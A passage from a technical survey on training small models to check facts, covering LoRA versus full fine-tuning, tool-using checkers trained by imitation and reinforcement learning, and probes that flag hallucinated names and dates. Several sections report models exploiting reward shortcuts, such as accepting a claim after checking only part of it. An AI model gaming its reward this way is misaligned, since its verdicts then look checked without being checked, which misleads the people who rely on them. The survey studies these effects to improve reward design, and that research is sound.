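| Encoder, learning rates chosen by search | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Decoder, verdict only | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict followed by a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

At the usual learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points when the models trained on verdicts alone. The encoder's gap disappeared when Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method and picked the best for each. The result was well within the 2-point margin they had set beforehand for treating the methods as equivalent. They didn't repeat the search for the decoder, but its gap also closed when they trained it to add a reason to its verdict.

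LoRA was much more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a bad learning rate. At five times the usual rate, LoRA's validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. A developer who tries only one learning rate could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

Earlier comparisons, which Alderete and colleagues review, mostly found that LoRA performed slightly worse than full fine-tuning. Across more than 100 language tasks, it averaged about 2 points lower. The gap was larger for programming and mathematics, where a model may have to learn more new material. Performance also depends on which matrices have adapters. On one Llama model, adapters on every matrix matched full fine-tuning, but adapters on only two of the attention matrices, which help the model relate words to one another, did worse.

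Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, found even less difference between full fine-tuning and low-rank methods when they trained models to answer questions. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of full fine-tuning was within 0.4 points of the best of three low-rank methods. Their models generated text rather than checking it, and they tried only one full fine-tuning set-up for each combination.

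So a checker trained with LoRA is probably as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as a fully fine-tuned one if the developer tests several learning rates. The training data seems to matter more than the choice of method, and full fine-tuning doesn't prevent a model from learning shortcuts. Alderete and colleagues also tested their models on harmless prompts that merely look harmful. The LoRA models wrongly flagged 29–66% of them and the fully fine-tuned models 27–53%. A model with 8 billion weights and without this training flagged only 2–3%, though it had scored lower than nearly all the trained models on the original test.

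## Training small models to choose and use the tools

Most of the LoRA-tuned models described so far receive their evidence with the claim. A checker that finds its own evidence must also decide which tool to use, what to search for, whether the results are good enough, and when to stop. FacTool and SAFE use prompts and fixed rules for these decisions. Developers can instead train a small model to make them, either by having it imitate a stronger model or by rewarding it when a check succeeds.

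### Imitating a stronger model

A trajectory is the full record of one check, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from its checker, HaluAgent. A chatbot says that a trip with 3 hours of driving, a 30-minute stop and another 1.5 hours of driving takes 4 hours in total. HaluAgent splits the chatbot's answer into sentences and looks up the formula for average speed. It then sends "3+0.5+1.5" to a calculator, gets 5, and marks the sentence as wrong. GPT-4 missed the error both with a prompt alone and with a search engine, which it used to confirm the formula.

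HaluAgent can use a search engine, a calculator, a code runner, a word counter and a "semantic checker", which looks for irrelevant or contradictory statements. It stores a verdict and evidence for each sentence and reviews them together at the end, when it can reject a correct calculation that relies on an earlier wrong result.

To make the training data, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 check 2,500 texts in Chinese and English with these tools. They kept the 2,017 trajectories in which GPT-4 used the tools properly and its verdict matched the known label. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Baichuan2-Chat, an open model, to reproduce GPT-4's side of each trajectory. If $c_i$ is everything up to turn $i$, $t_i$ is the next thought and $a_i$ the next action, training minimises

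$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i, a_i \mid c_i)$$

The model reads the tool results as part of $c_i$, but the loss doesn't cover them, so the model learns only how to respond to search results. If the loss did cover them, training would also teach the model to write search results itself, and so to make up evidence.

The table gives overall accuracy on test examples from the datasets used in training.

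| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B, prompt only | 46.4% |
| HaluAgent 7B | 79.7% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 69.8% |
| GPT-4, with HaluAgent's tools and procedure | 85.1% |

On two datasets that HaluAgent hadn't trained on, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 70.0%.

The 33-point gain in the table combines the effects of training and tools, because the untrained model couldn't follow the procedure and had to work without tools. On some tasks, the tool's output practically determines the verdict. When checking whether a text had the required length, both sizes of HaluAgent and GPT-4 with tools scored 100%. On two sets of factual questions, where the checker has to interpret search results, the 7B model scored about 11 points lower than GPT-4 with tools.

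HaluAgent also partly depends on GPT-4, because its semantic checker calls GPT-4 whenever it runs. A developer who wants to run HaluAgent entirely on local hardware would have to replace that tool, which might reduce accuracy.

HaluAgent could use tools that weren't in its training data. Cheng and colleagues added a translator and a calendar, with instructions and two examples, and the model used the translator in over 95% of the relevant cases and the calendar in all of them. This shows that it can follow instructions for a new tool. But the test questions were simple, such as how many days separate two dates, so the results don't show that it would choose well in a harder case.

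### Veri-R1's reward

Imitation limits the model to the searches its teacher happened to make. Veri-R1, by He and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model receives a claim, writes a plan, and can search a fixed collection up to three times, reasoning after each search. It then gives a label and lists the passages it relied on. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{label}}\, w + \frac{|E_{\text{pred}} \cap E_{\text{gold}}|}{|E_{\text{pred}} \cup E_{\text{gold}}|} + R_{\text{format}}$$

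$R_{\text{label}}$ is 2 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The fraction compares the passages the model chose, $E_{\text{pred}}$, with those human annotators chose, $E_{\text{gold}}$, so both missing and unnecessary passages reduce it. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model followed the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The weight $w$ reduces the reward for lucky guesses. For supported and refuted claims, it is 1 if the model chose every gold passage, 0.5 if it chose more than half of them, and 0 otherwise. For claims whose correct label is "not enough information", it is always 1, because there may be no evidence to find.

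Suppose a claim is supported and has three gold passages. The model answers "supported" and lists four passages, two of them correct. It found two thirds of the gold evidence, so $w$ is 0.5. The two lists share two passages and contain five different ones in total, so the evidence term is 2/5. With the right format, the reward is

$$2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4$$

Choosing exactly the three gold passages would have earned 4. Choosing one of them and nothing else would have earned 1.33, even with the right label.

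The model makes several attempts at each claim, and training compares their rewards. If $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, each attempt gets the score

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment with ThinknCheck. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), requires only gold labels and passages, not example trajectories. If every attempt at a claim earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that claim.

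### What online training added

He and colleagues compared this "online" training with two alternatives. In supervised tuning, the model imitated reasoning that GPT-4o had written. In offline reinforcement learning, it received the evidence with each claim and didn't search. All the models then searched during testing. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B and, for comparison, GPT-4o without any of this training. Joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if both the label and the list of evidence are right. For claims without enough information, only the label has to be right.

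| Test set | Untrained | Supervised | Offline | Online | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 17% | 16% | 19% | 29% | 27% |
| EX-FEVER | 18% | 18% | 18% | 32% | 25% |
| FEVER | 19% | 20% | 30% | 49% | 41% |
| SciFact | 23% | 24% | 28% | 39% | 38% |
| HoVer | 46% | 44% | 46% | 54% | 59% |

The training claims came from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, but online training also helped on the other three datasets. Results were similar for a Llama model of the same size.

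The trained model outscored GPT-4o on four datasets largely because it cited evidence more precisely. GPT-4o's label accuracy was 4 to 12 points higher on every dataset except EX-FEVER, but it listed unnecessary passages more often.

Supervised tuning had almost no effect here, although imitation had seemed to help HaluAgent a lot. He and colleagues suggest that their model copied the form of GPT-4o's reasoning without learning to verify claims. Qwen could also already search when prompted, while Baichuan2-Chat couldn't follow HaluAgent's procedure at all and so had more to learn from imitation.

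Supervised tuning used LoRA, while the settings for reinforcement learning list no adapter, which suggests that it trained all the weights. The two methods may therefore have differed in both the training signal and the number of trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA caused the weak result.

Removing parts of the reward made the model worse at handling evidence. Without the evidence term, Qwen's evidence score improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the weight $w$, the share of answers that included all the gold passages fell sharply after about 60 steps. He and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a shortcut, such as accepting a claim after checking only part of it.

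### When the model should say it doesn't know

Veri-R1's reward also encourages a model to answer "not enough information" when it has found nothing useful, as a careful checker should. If the model has found none of the gold passages, it earns no label reward for "supported" or "refuted", even if the answer is right, but it can still earn the full 2 points for "not enough information".

On SciFact, this tendency may have gone too far. Qwen's label accuracy rose by 9 points, but nearly all of that gain came from claims without enough evidence, where its accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. It gave the right label and found all the evidence for 19% of supported claims, down from 27%.

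He and colleagues also report that larger untrained models are more reluctant to answer "not enough information", which they attribute to overconfidence. Their Qwen results support the link between size and reluctance. On FEVER, the model with 3 billion weights recognised 50% of the claims with this label, while the one with 7 billion recognised only 24%. The larger model also did worse on the other three datasets that use the label. But the larger Llama model did slightly better than the smaller one on all four datasets, so size alone doesn't explain the reluctance.

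The training data is another reason for caution, because some of the original labels were wrong. One dataset labelled the claim that Honda Racing is an annual event as refuted, but its evidence only described a Honda motorcycle. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the claims with their evidence and kept only those for which it reproduced the annotators' label and evidence exactly, about 70% of the total. Like ThinknCheck's filter, this probably removed hard claims along with the mistakes. They also used GPT-4o to select clearer test claims from HoVer, so real claims are likely to be messier than the ones in these experiments.

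### Rewarding the steps before the verdict

Veri-R1 scores only the final answer, so a good query earns no reward if the model later misreads the result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, reward three stages separately. Their model, ProFact, writes questions about a claim, searches for the answers and chooses a verdict. It earns rewards for questions and answers worded like those of human annotators, and for the right verdict.

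They trained four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights on AVeriTeC, with and without the rewards for the earlier stages. These rewards raised accuracy from 63–66% to 69–70%. They also raised the official AVeriTeC score, which counts a verdict only if the questions and answers are close enough to the annotators', from 31–39% to 46–48%. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the rewards help, because the official score partly measures the same resemblance that training rewarded. A good question could get a low reward if its wording differed from the annotators'. The method also needs human-written questions for every training claim.

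Partial credit can also help in GRPO training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that, for a model of only 0.8 billion weights trained on question answering, giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact answers, even when success was measured by exact answers. A possible reason is that a weak model often fails on every attempt, and GRPO learns by comparing attempts, so it learns nothing when they all score zero, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

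### Imitation followed by reinforcement

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, can search the web or open a page, up to 30 times per claim. The environment blocks fact-checking websites and anything published after the claim, so the model can't look up a professional verdict.

For the imitation stage, one model proposed each step, and GPT-5.1 approved or revised it before the tool ran, without seeing the correct label. A bad query affects later steps, so correcting it early can improve the rest of the trajectory. Wang and colleagues kept 4,361 trajectories that ended in the right verdict and used more than three tool calls.

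Reinforcement learning then used claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earned 1 point, good formatting 0.05, and efficient tool use up to 0.15. The efficiency bonus halved for every two calls beyond the number in the shortest successful attempt at the same claim. If the shortest took five calls, an attempt with nine earned a quarter of the bonus. Attempts with three calls or fewer earned no efficiency bonus, so the model was not given extra reward for stopping too soon.

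The results show the effects of tools and training separately. The table averages accuracy over the three datasets that supplied training claims and the three that didn't.

| Model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 45% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, with tools | 59% | 42% |
| After imitation | 67% | 49% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, with its own search | 74% | 56% |

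Access to tools alone added 3 points on the new datasets, while the two training stages together added 14. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by 10 points on familiar datasets but roughly matched it on new ones. Part of its lead on the familiar datasets therefore probably comes from learning how their claims are worded and labeled.

In a single run on ClaimPlus, a dataset outside the training data, ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy from 62.5% after imitation to 52.5%. Adding the tool bonus and giving more weight to rare labels, such as "not enough information", raised it to 65.6%. Without the extra weight, the learning signal from claims without enough evidence faded almost to zero, which suggests that a reward based mainly on correct verdicts can leave a model poorly trained on rare labels.

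OpenFC's imitation stage updated all the model's weights rather than training an adapter. Reinforcement learning then continued from that model and took four and a half days on eight high-end GPUs.

### Checking a whole answer with a few searches

Veri-R1, ProFact and OpenFC check one claim at a time. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check a long chatbot answer in one trajectory. The model extracts the claims, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a one-sentence summary of the evidence, and uses that to judge the whole group.

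Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training trajectories after seeing the correct claims and labels. Zheng and colleagues told it to reach those labels through genuine evidence and rejected any trajectory that mentioned the answer key. They kept 1,447. A model that knows the answer can still make weak evidence look convincing, but human experts approved 98% of the trajectories they spot-checked.

With training and access to search, the share of unsupported claims that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 89% to 42% in one test set and from 90% to 36% in another.

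The model ran about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE and 16 for the older system that searched least. Related claims often need the same page, so searching separately for each one wastes effort. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule on one test set, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer and macro-F1 fell from 74% to 72%.

The confidence ratings are only a rough guide to accuracy. Verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects lead to vague queries. For example, a search about Einstein's Nobel Prize can return both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, the year he received it. As with FIRE, the model may never search for the evidence that would correct a high-confidence error.

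Zheng and colleagues added a further training stage for cases where the model had found enough evidence but chosen the wrong label. They made 794 pairs of trajectories that differed only in the corrected verdicts, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version. About half of the pairs corrected a false "supported" and the rest a false "unsupported", so the model couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 39% to 34% without lowering macro-F1.

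### Training only the choice of source

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate program to direct its searches. *ToE* (Tree of Evidence; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a claim into smaller claims whenever the evidence is too weak for a verdict. For each of these, a small neural network chooses among eight actions, including searching Wikipedia, academic papers, social media or fact-checking sites, looking for counter-evidence, and stopping. The language model writes the queries and reads the results.

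The network takes 29 numbers as input, such as the type of claim and how many supporting passages the search has found. Its layer sizes imply about 29,000 weights, less than half the number a rank-8 adapter adds to a single 4096 by 4096 matrix. It learned to choose academic papers most often for scientific claims and fact-checking sites most often for political ones.

ToE's network gets most of its reward when a search raises a reliability score, which comes from another small network trained on a language model's judgments. The reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, so the network could be rewarded for finding planted evidence that looks authoritative.

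With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, ToE had the highest accuracy on all four test sets. One set contained only rewritten false claims. ToE scored 64% on it and the next-best method scored 40%, but a checker that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, another method did better than ToE on two of the four sets. Each trial used only 50 claims.

ToE can also search PolitiFact, the source of one of its test sets, so it may find the published verdict. On a separate set of 30 claims, removing Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites reduced accuracy from 80% to 57%. The difference is only seven claims, but it suggests that ToE might do much worse on a new claim that no professional has checked.

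### LoRA and learned tool use

LoRA would suit this work because it saves memory and the trajectories can be very long, but hardly any of these systems clearly used it.

| System | Training method | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| HaluAgent | Imitation | Not stated |
| Veri-R1, supervised comparison | Imitation | LoRA adapter |
| Veri-R1 | Reinforcement learning | No adapter listed, probably all |
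| ProFact | Reinforcement learning | No adapter listed, probably all |
| OpenFC | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | All |
| EAVer | Imitation, then preference pairs | No adapter listed, probably all |
| ToE | Reinforcement learning | A separate small network |

Among the tool-using models, only the supervised one that He and colleagues built for comparison is confirmed to use LoRA, and it barely improved. Rao and colleagues combined LoRA with reinforcement learning in ThinknCheck, but that model receives its documents and uses no tools. LoRA is therefore almost untested for learned tool use in fact-checking.

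Work on other tasks is more encouraging. *ToolBrain* (2025), a framework for training tool-using models with reinforcement learning, supports both LoRA and QLoRA, though its main test is searching email. In *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning worked about equally well for training a model to decide which searches to run before answering a question about an image. Only the LoRA-tuned model could still answer ordinary questions about images, which would matter to a developer who wants the same model to write answers and check them.

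A direct test would be to repeat Veri-R1's online training with an adapter and change nothing else. The original training took about 15 hours per 100 steps on two GPUs, so the experiment would need fairly little compute.

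## Detecting fabricated names and dates from a model's internal activity

The checkers described so far need documents or a search engine every time they judge a text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a model with search only to label training data. They then train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the generator's internal activity. The probe scores each token as the generator writes, with no search and almost no extra computation.

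A probe can't supply a date the generator never learned, but it may detect that the generator is guessing. It could therefore help even if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a checker with only the generator's training can't tell a true birthday from a false one. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found patterns of activity corresponding to whether a model has learned about a given person or thing. If the probe detects these patterns, it would probably miss a falsehood the generator learned as fact, such as the toaster hoax. The probe also gives the reader no evidence to inspect.

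### Labelling long answers by search

To build their training data, Obeso and colleagues needed questions that would produce detailed answers. LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, often drew vague ones, so they wrote LongFact++, which is ten times larger. Most of it is 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with citations, and the facts of landmark US court cases. They used only famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about obscure ones, and a refusal contains nothing to label. Each prompt also includes a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

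After the generator answers, Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the entities, such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. It searches the web for each one and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as an invented one.

The focus on entities follows *HalluEntity*, an earlier dataset of labelled biographies. SAFE rewrites a text into separate claims, so its verdicts don't apply to particular words in the original. An entity is a span, or run of tokens, in the original text, so each of those tokens can take the entity's label. Claude occasionally labels a passage that isn't in the answer, so Obeso and colleagues discard any span they can't match to the text.

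### Training on the highest-scoring token

For token $i$, the generator's activity at one layer is a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_i$. The probe multiplies these by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The probe sits about 95% of the way through the model's layers. Training a linear probe adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, while training a LoRA probe also adjusts adapters in all the earlier layers, which can make real and invented entities easier to tell apart.

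The labels cover whole spans, but an error may be in only one part. If a generator writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, perhaps only the final token, "02", is at fault. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary training would compare each score with the label "hallucinated" and penalise the first three heavily, although nothing is wrong with "born in". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second term that uses only the highest score in the span:

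$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, $y$ is the label of a token or span, and $w_i$ is 10 inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere. In the example, the four tokens have an average penalty of 2.10 before weighting, while the highest score alone has a penalty of 0.11. If the year were right, the same score of 0.9 would have a penalty of 2.30, so the probe has to keep every score low in a supported span. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe goes from learning from every token to concentrating on the highest-scoring token in each span.

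### Detection on long answers

The main comparison is with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. For each entity, the generator writes ten new continuations from the point just before it, and GPT-4.1 groups those that mean the same thing. If a share $p(c)$ falls into group $c$, the score is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

When a model is asked for the same date ten times, the entropy of its answers is 0 nats if all ten match, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The entropy is also 0 if the model repeats the same wrong date every time.

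The table gives the AUC, then recall at a 10% false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues kept HealthBench, a set of medical questions, out of training.

| Test set and generator | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72, 27% | 0.85, 59% | 0.89, 68% |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65, 24% | 0.86, 58% | 0.90, 68% |
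| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |

Even the linear probes beat semantic entropy by a wide margin, and semantic entropy requires ten extra continuations per entity. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, a separate project, tested models with up to 405 billion weights. Its probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

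The error rates are still high for a reader. In a long answer with 60 entities, 12 of them fabricated, the LoRA probe would flag about nine of the fabrications and about five true details, based on its rates for the larger Llama on LongFact.

These scores also assume that someone has already marked where the entities are. The test ignores high scores on the words in between, which a user would see as false alarms. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to find entities and another to judge them, using text that Gemma-3-12B generated from LongFact++ prompts and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. The judging probe had an AUC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. In live use, the system had to find the entities itself, in text from a further-trained version of Gemma. It caught 56% of the hallucinated ones, and 85% of its flags were right. An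 AUC can't be compared directly with figures at a single threshold, and they hadn't tuned their threshold for this test. Still, the system missed far more hallucinations than a reader might expect from an AUC of 0.94.

A more complicated probe may not help much. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) averaged the internal activity for factual examples and for hallucinated ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Classifying examples by their position along this direction gave an AUC of 0.83, and removing the direction reduced detection to chance. A plain linear classifier on all the activity reached 0.95 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. They tested ready-made examples, though, and limit their conclusion to that setting.

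In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report the opposite on Obeso and colleagues' released labels. Their small neural network had an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. But each probe's accuracy is identical to its AUC to four decimal places in every row, so the table almost certainly contains an error.

### What labelling errors do to the scores

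Claude's labels are only moderately reliable. A human annotator independently checked 50 spans and agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling process caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, but also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. They caution that real answers may be harder to label, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

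Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out as an entity, so it must have failed to pick out the other 175. In training, a fabrication that Claude misses counts as ordinary text, which teaches the probe to give it a low score, though the extra weight on labelled spans reduces this effect. In testing, a missed fabrication doesn't count at all. If Claude also misses a fifth of the fabrications in real answers, and the probe catches none of those, the probe's recall for the larger Llama would be 58% rather than 72%.

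The probe learns from the false labels to flag true details, and the labels also distort the test results. Suppose Claude picks out 1,000 entities, of which 800 are true and 200 are fabricated. With a 15.8% error rate on the true entities, it would label 126 of them as hallucinated. A perfect probe would flag only the 200 fabrications, so it would appear to catch 200 of 326 hallucinations, or 61%.

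Some of the probe's apparent misses may therefore be Claude's mistakes. But Claude's mistakes could also inflate the probe's score. Claude probably fails to confirm obscure facts most often, and a probe that responds to obscurity would be marked correct for repeating those errors. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the smaller Llama's AUC only from 0.910 to 0.923, but two models from one developer may well make similar mistakes.

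Labels are easier to get right when a database holds the answer. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked generated references against the OpenAlex catalogue and used a model that could search for evidence in the unclear cases. Experts agreed with 93% of the 200 labels they reviewed.

### Other subjects and other models

Two further tests don't depend on Claude's labels, because the questions have known answers. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the LoRA probes had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the generator got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removes the questions it answered inconsistently, which are probably the hardest to classify.

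On mathematics problems, the LoRA probes reached 0.88 with both Llama models, although they were trained only on entities. Each solution's score was its highest token score. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 with the smaller Llama and 0.79 with the larger one, so the probes' lead was much narrower than on long answers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

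A detector for mathematics can also be a separate model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained one with 0.6 billion weights to mark the wrong tokens in a solution. On one benchmark its F1 score was 64%, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. But it wrongly marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, while QwQ-32B marked almost none.

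Chen and colleagues' citation study makes a general signal of correctness less likely. They trained a separate linear probe for each part of a reference: authors, title, venue, year and DOI. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to guessing. Obeso and colleagues' probes did about equally well on people, dates and organisations, perhaps because they were trained on all of them together. That wouldn't explain the result on mathematics, though, and the two studies' findings remain hard to reconcile. It is safer for developers to assume that a probe needs training examples of every kind of error it should catch.

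A probe can also check text that another model wrote. The probe's own model processes the text, and the probe scores the resulting activity. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check. In this setting the probe probably detects whether its own model recognises the facts, since it can't detect whether the writing model was guessing.

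To check a closed model's output, a fact-checker can run a second model on the text and probe that model's internal activity. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that this also works for groundedness. Its probes on a model that only read the answers had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, better than the same model's verdicts when asked directly. Each probe works only on the model it was trained on, because other models' activity has a different structure.

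In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) independently tested the LoRA probe. On questions without supporting documents, it had the highest AUC of twelve detectors, though this was only 0.72. The answers apparently came from an existing dataset rather than from the probe's own model, which may partly explain why the probe scored lower than in its original evaluation.

When documents were supplied, the LoRA probe averaged 0.83 at detecting whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.72 at classifying individual tokens. Ridder and colleagues' detector scored 0.86 and 0.87, but it had trained on this kind of task and on data from one of the test sets. Token-by-token scoring also puts the LoRA probe at a disadvantage, because its training rewards one high score per span, while the test requires a high score for every token in the span.

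### Keeping the generator unchanged

A linear probe reads the generator's internal activity without changing it, so the generated text stays the same. LoRA adapters change the activity that reaches the probe. The remaining layers use that same activity to produce the next token, so the adapters also change the text.

To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position it compares the adapted model's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_\theta$, with those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

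$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The sum covers every possible token $v$ and equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is its average over all positions. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to preserving the generator and less to detection.

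The table shows the trade-off for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original model's, and MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
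| LoRA, KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the generator is about as good as before and the probe loses only 0.004 of its AUC. The penalty matters because the LoRA results on long answers reported above came from adapters with a weaker penalty of a different kind, and with that penalty the smaller Llama won only 34% of its comparisons. A developer could also detach the adapter while the model writes and attach it for a second pass over the finished text, but then there would be no warning during writing and the model would have to process everything twice.

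Some changes to the generator may be welcome. Obeso and colleagues noticed a few examples in which the adapted model, trained with little regularisation, expressed uncertainty. When asked about a referee, it still gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm the answer.

Ridder and colleagues produced such a change deliberately by training a detector and the generator's answers together through one adapter. They tested this on questions about supplied documents, half of which lacked the answer. For Llama-2-7B, joint training reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 57% to 13%, while training on good answers alone reduced it only to 44%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, joint training reduced the share from 5.6% to 3.6%.

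### Stopping an answer midway

Because the probes score tokens as the model writes them, a system can stop before it finishes a doubtful answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using probes with the stronger KL penalty. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and replied that it didn't know. The table gives the results per 100 questions, calculated from their published rates.

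| Generator | Right answers, without and with stopping | Wrong answers, without and with stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2, 9.6 | 54.9, 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5, 2.9 | 24.0, 4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4, 1.3 | 75.0, 9.9 |

For the larger Llama, stopping removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%. On a benchmark that gives no credit for abstention, the kind Kalai and colleagues criticise, its score would instead fall from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too great for practical use.

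The rule would work even worse on long answers. If a probe flags 10% of true entities and its errors are independent, an accurate answer with 60 entities has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the end. Highlighting doubtful words makes more sense for long answers.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that directly adjusting internal activity did not correct hallucinations, even when probes could detect them. Chen and colleagues did improve the accuracy of references by suppressing selected neurons, so whether such adjustments work may depend on the method or the task.

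### Wrong relations between real entities

A detector that looks for fabricated names and dates has nothing obvious to flag in the sentence "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", because the error is in the comparison. Both planets are real, and neither name is out of place.

The labelling instructions cover some errors of this kind, because Claude must reject an entity that is real but wrong in its context, such as the wrong inventor's name. When Claude can't attribute the error to one name or date, it sometimes labels a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the person may never have joined it. But long spans are uncommon, so the probe has few examples of false relations to learn from. Half of all spans have five tokens or fewer, and only about a tenth have more than 13.

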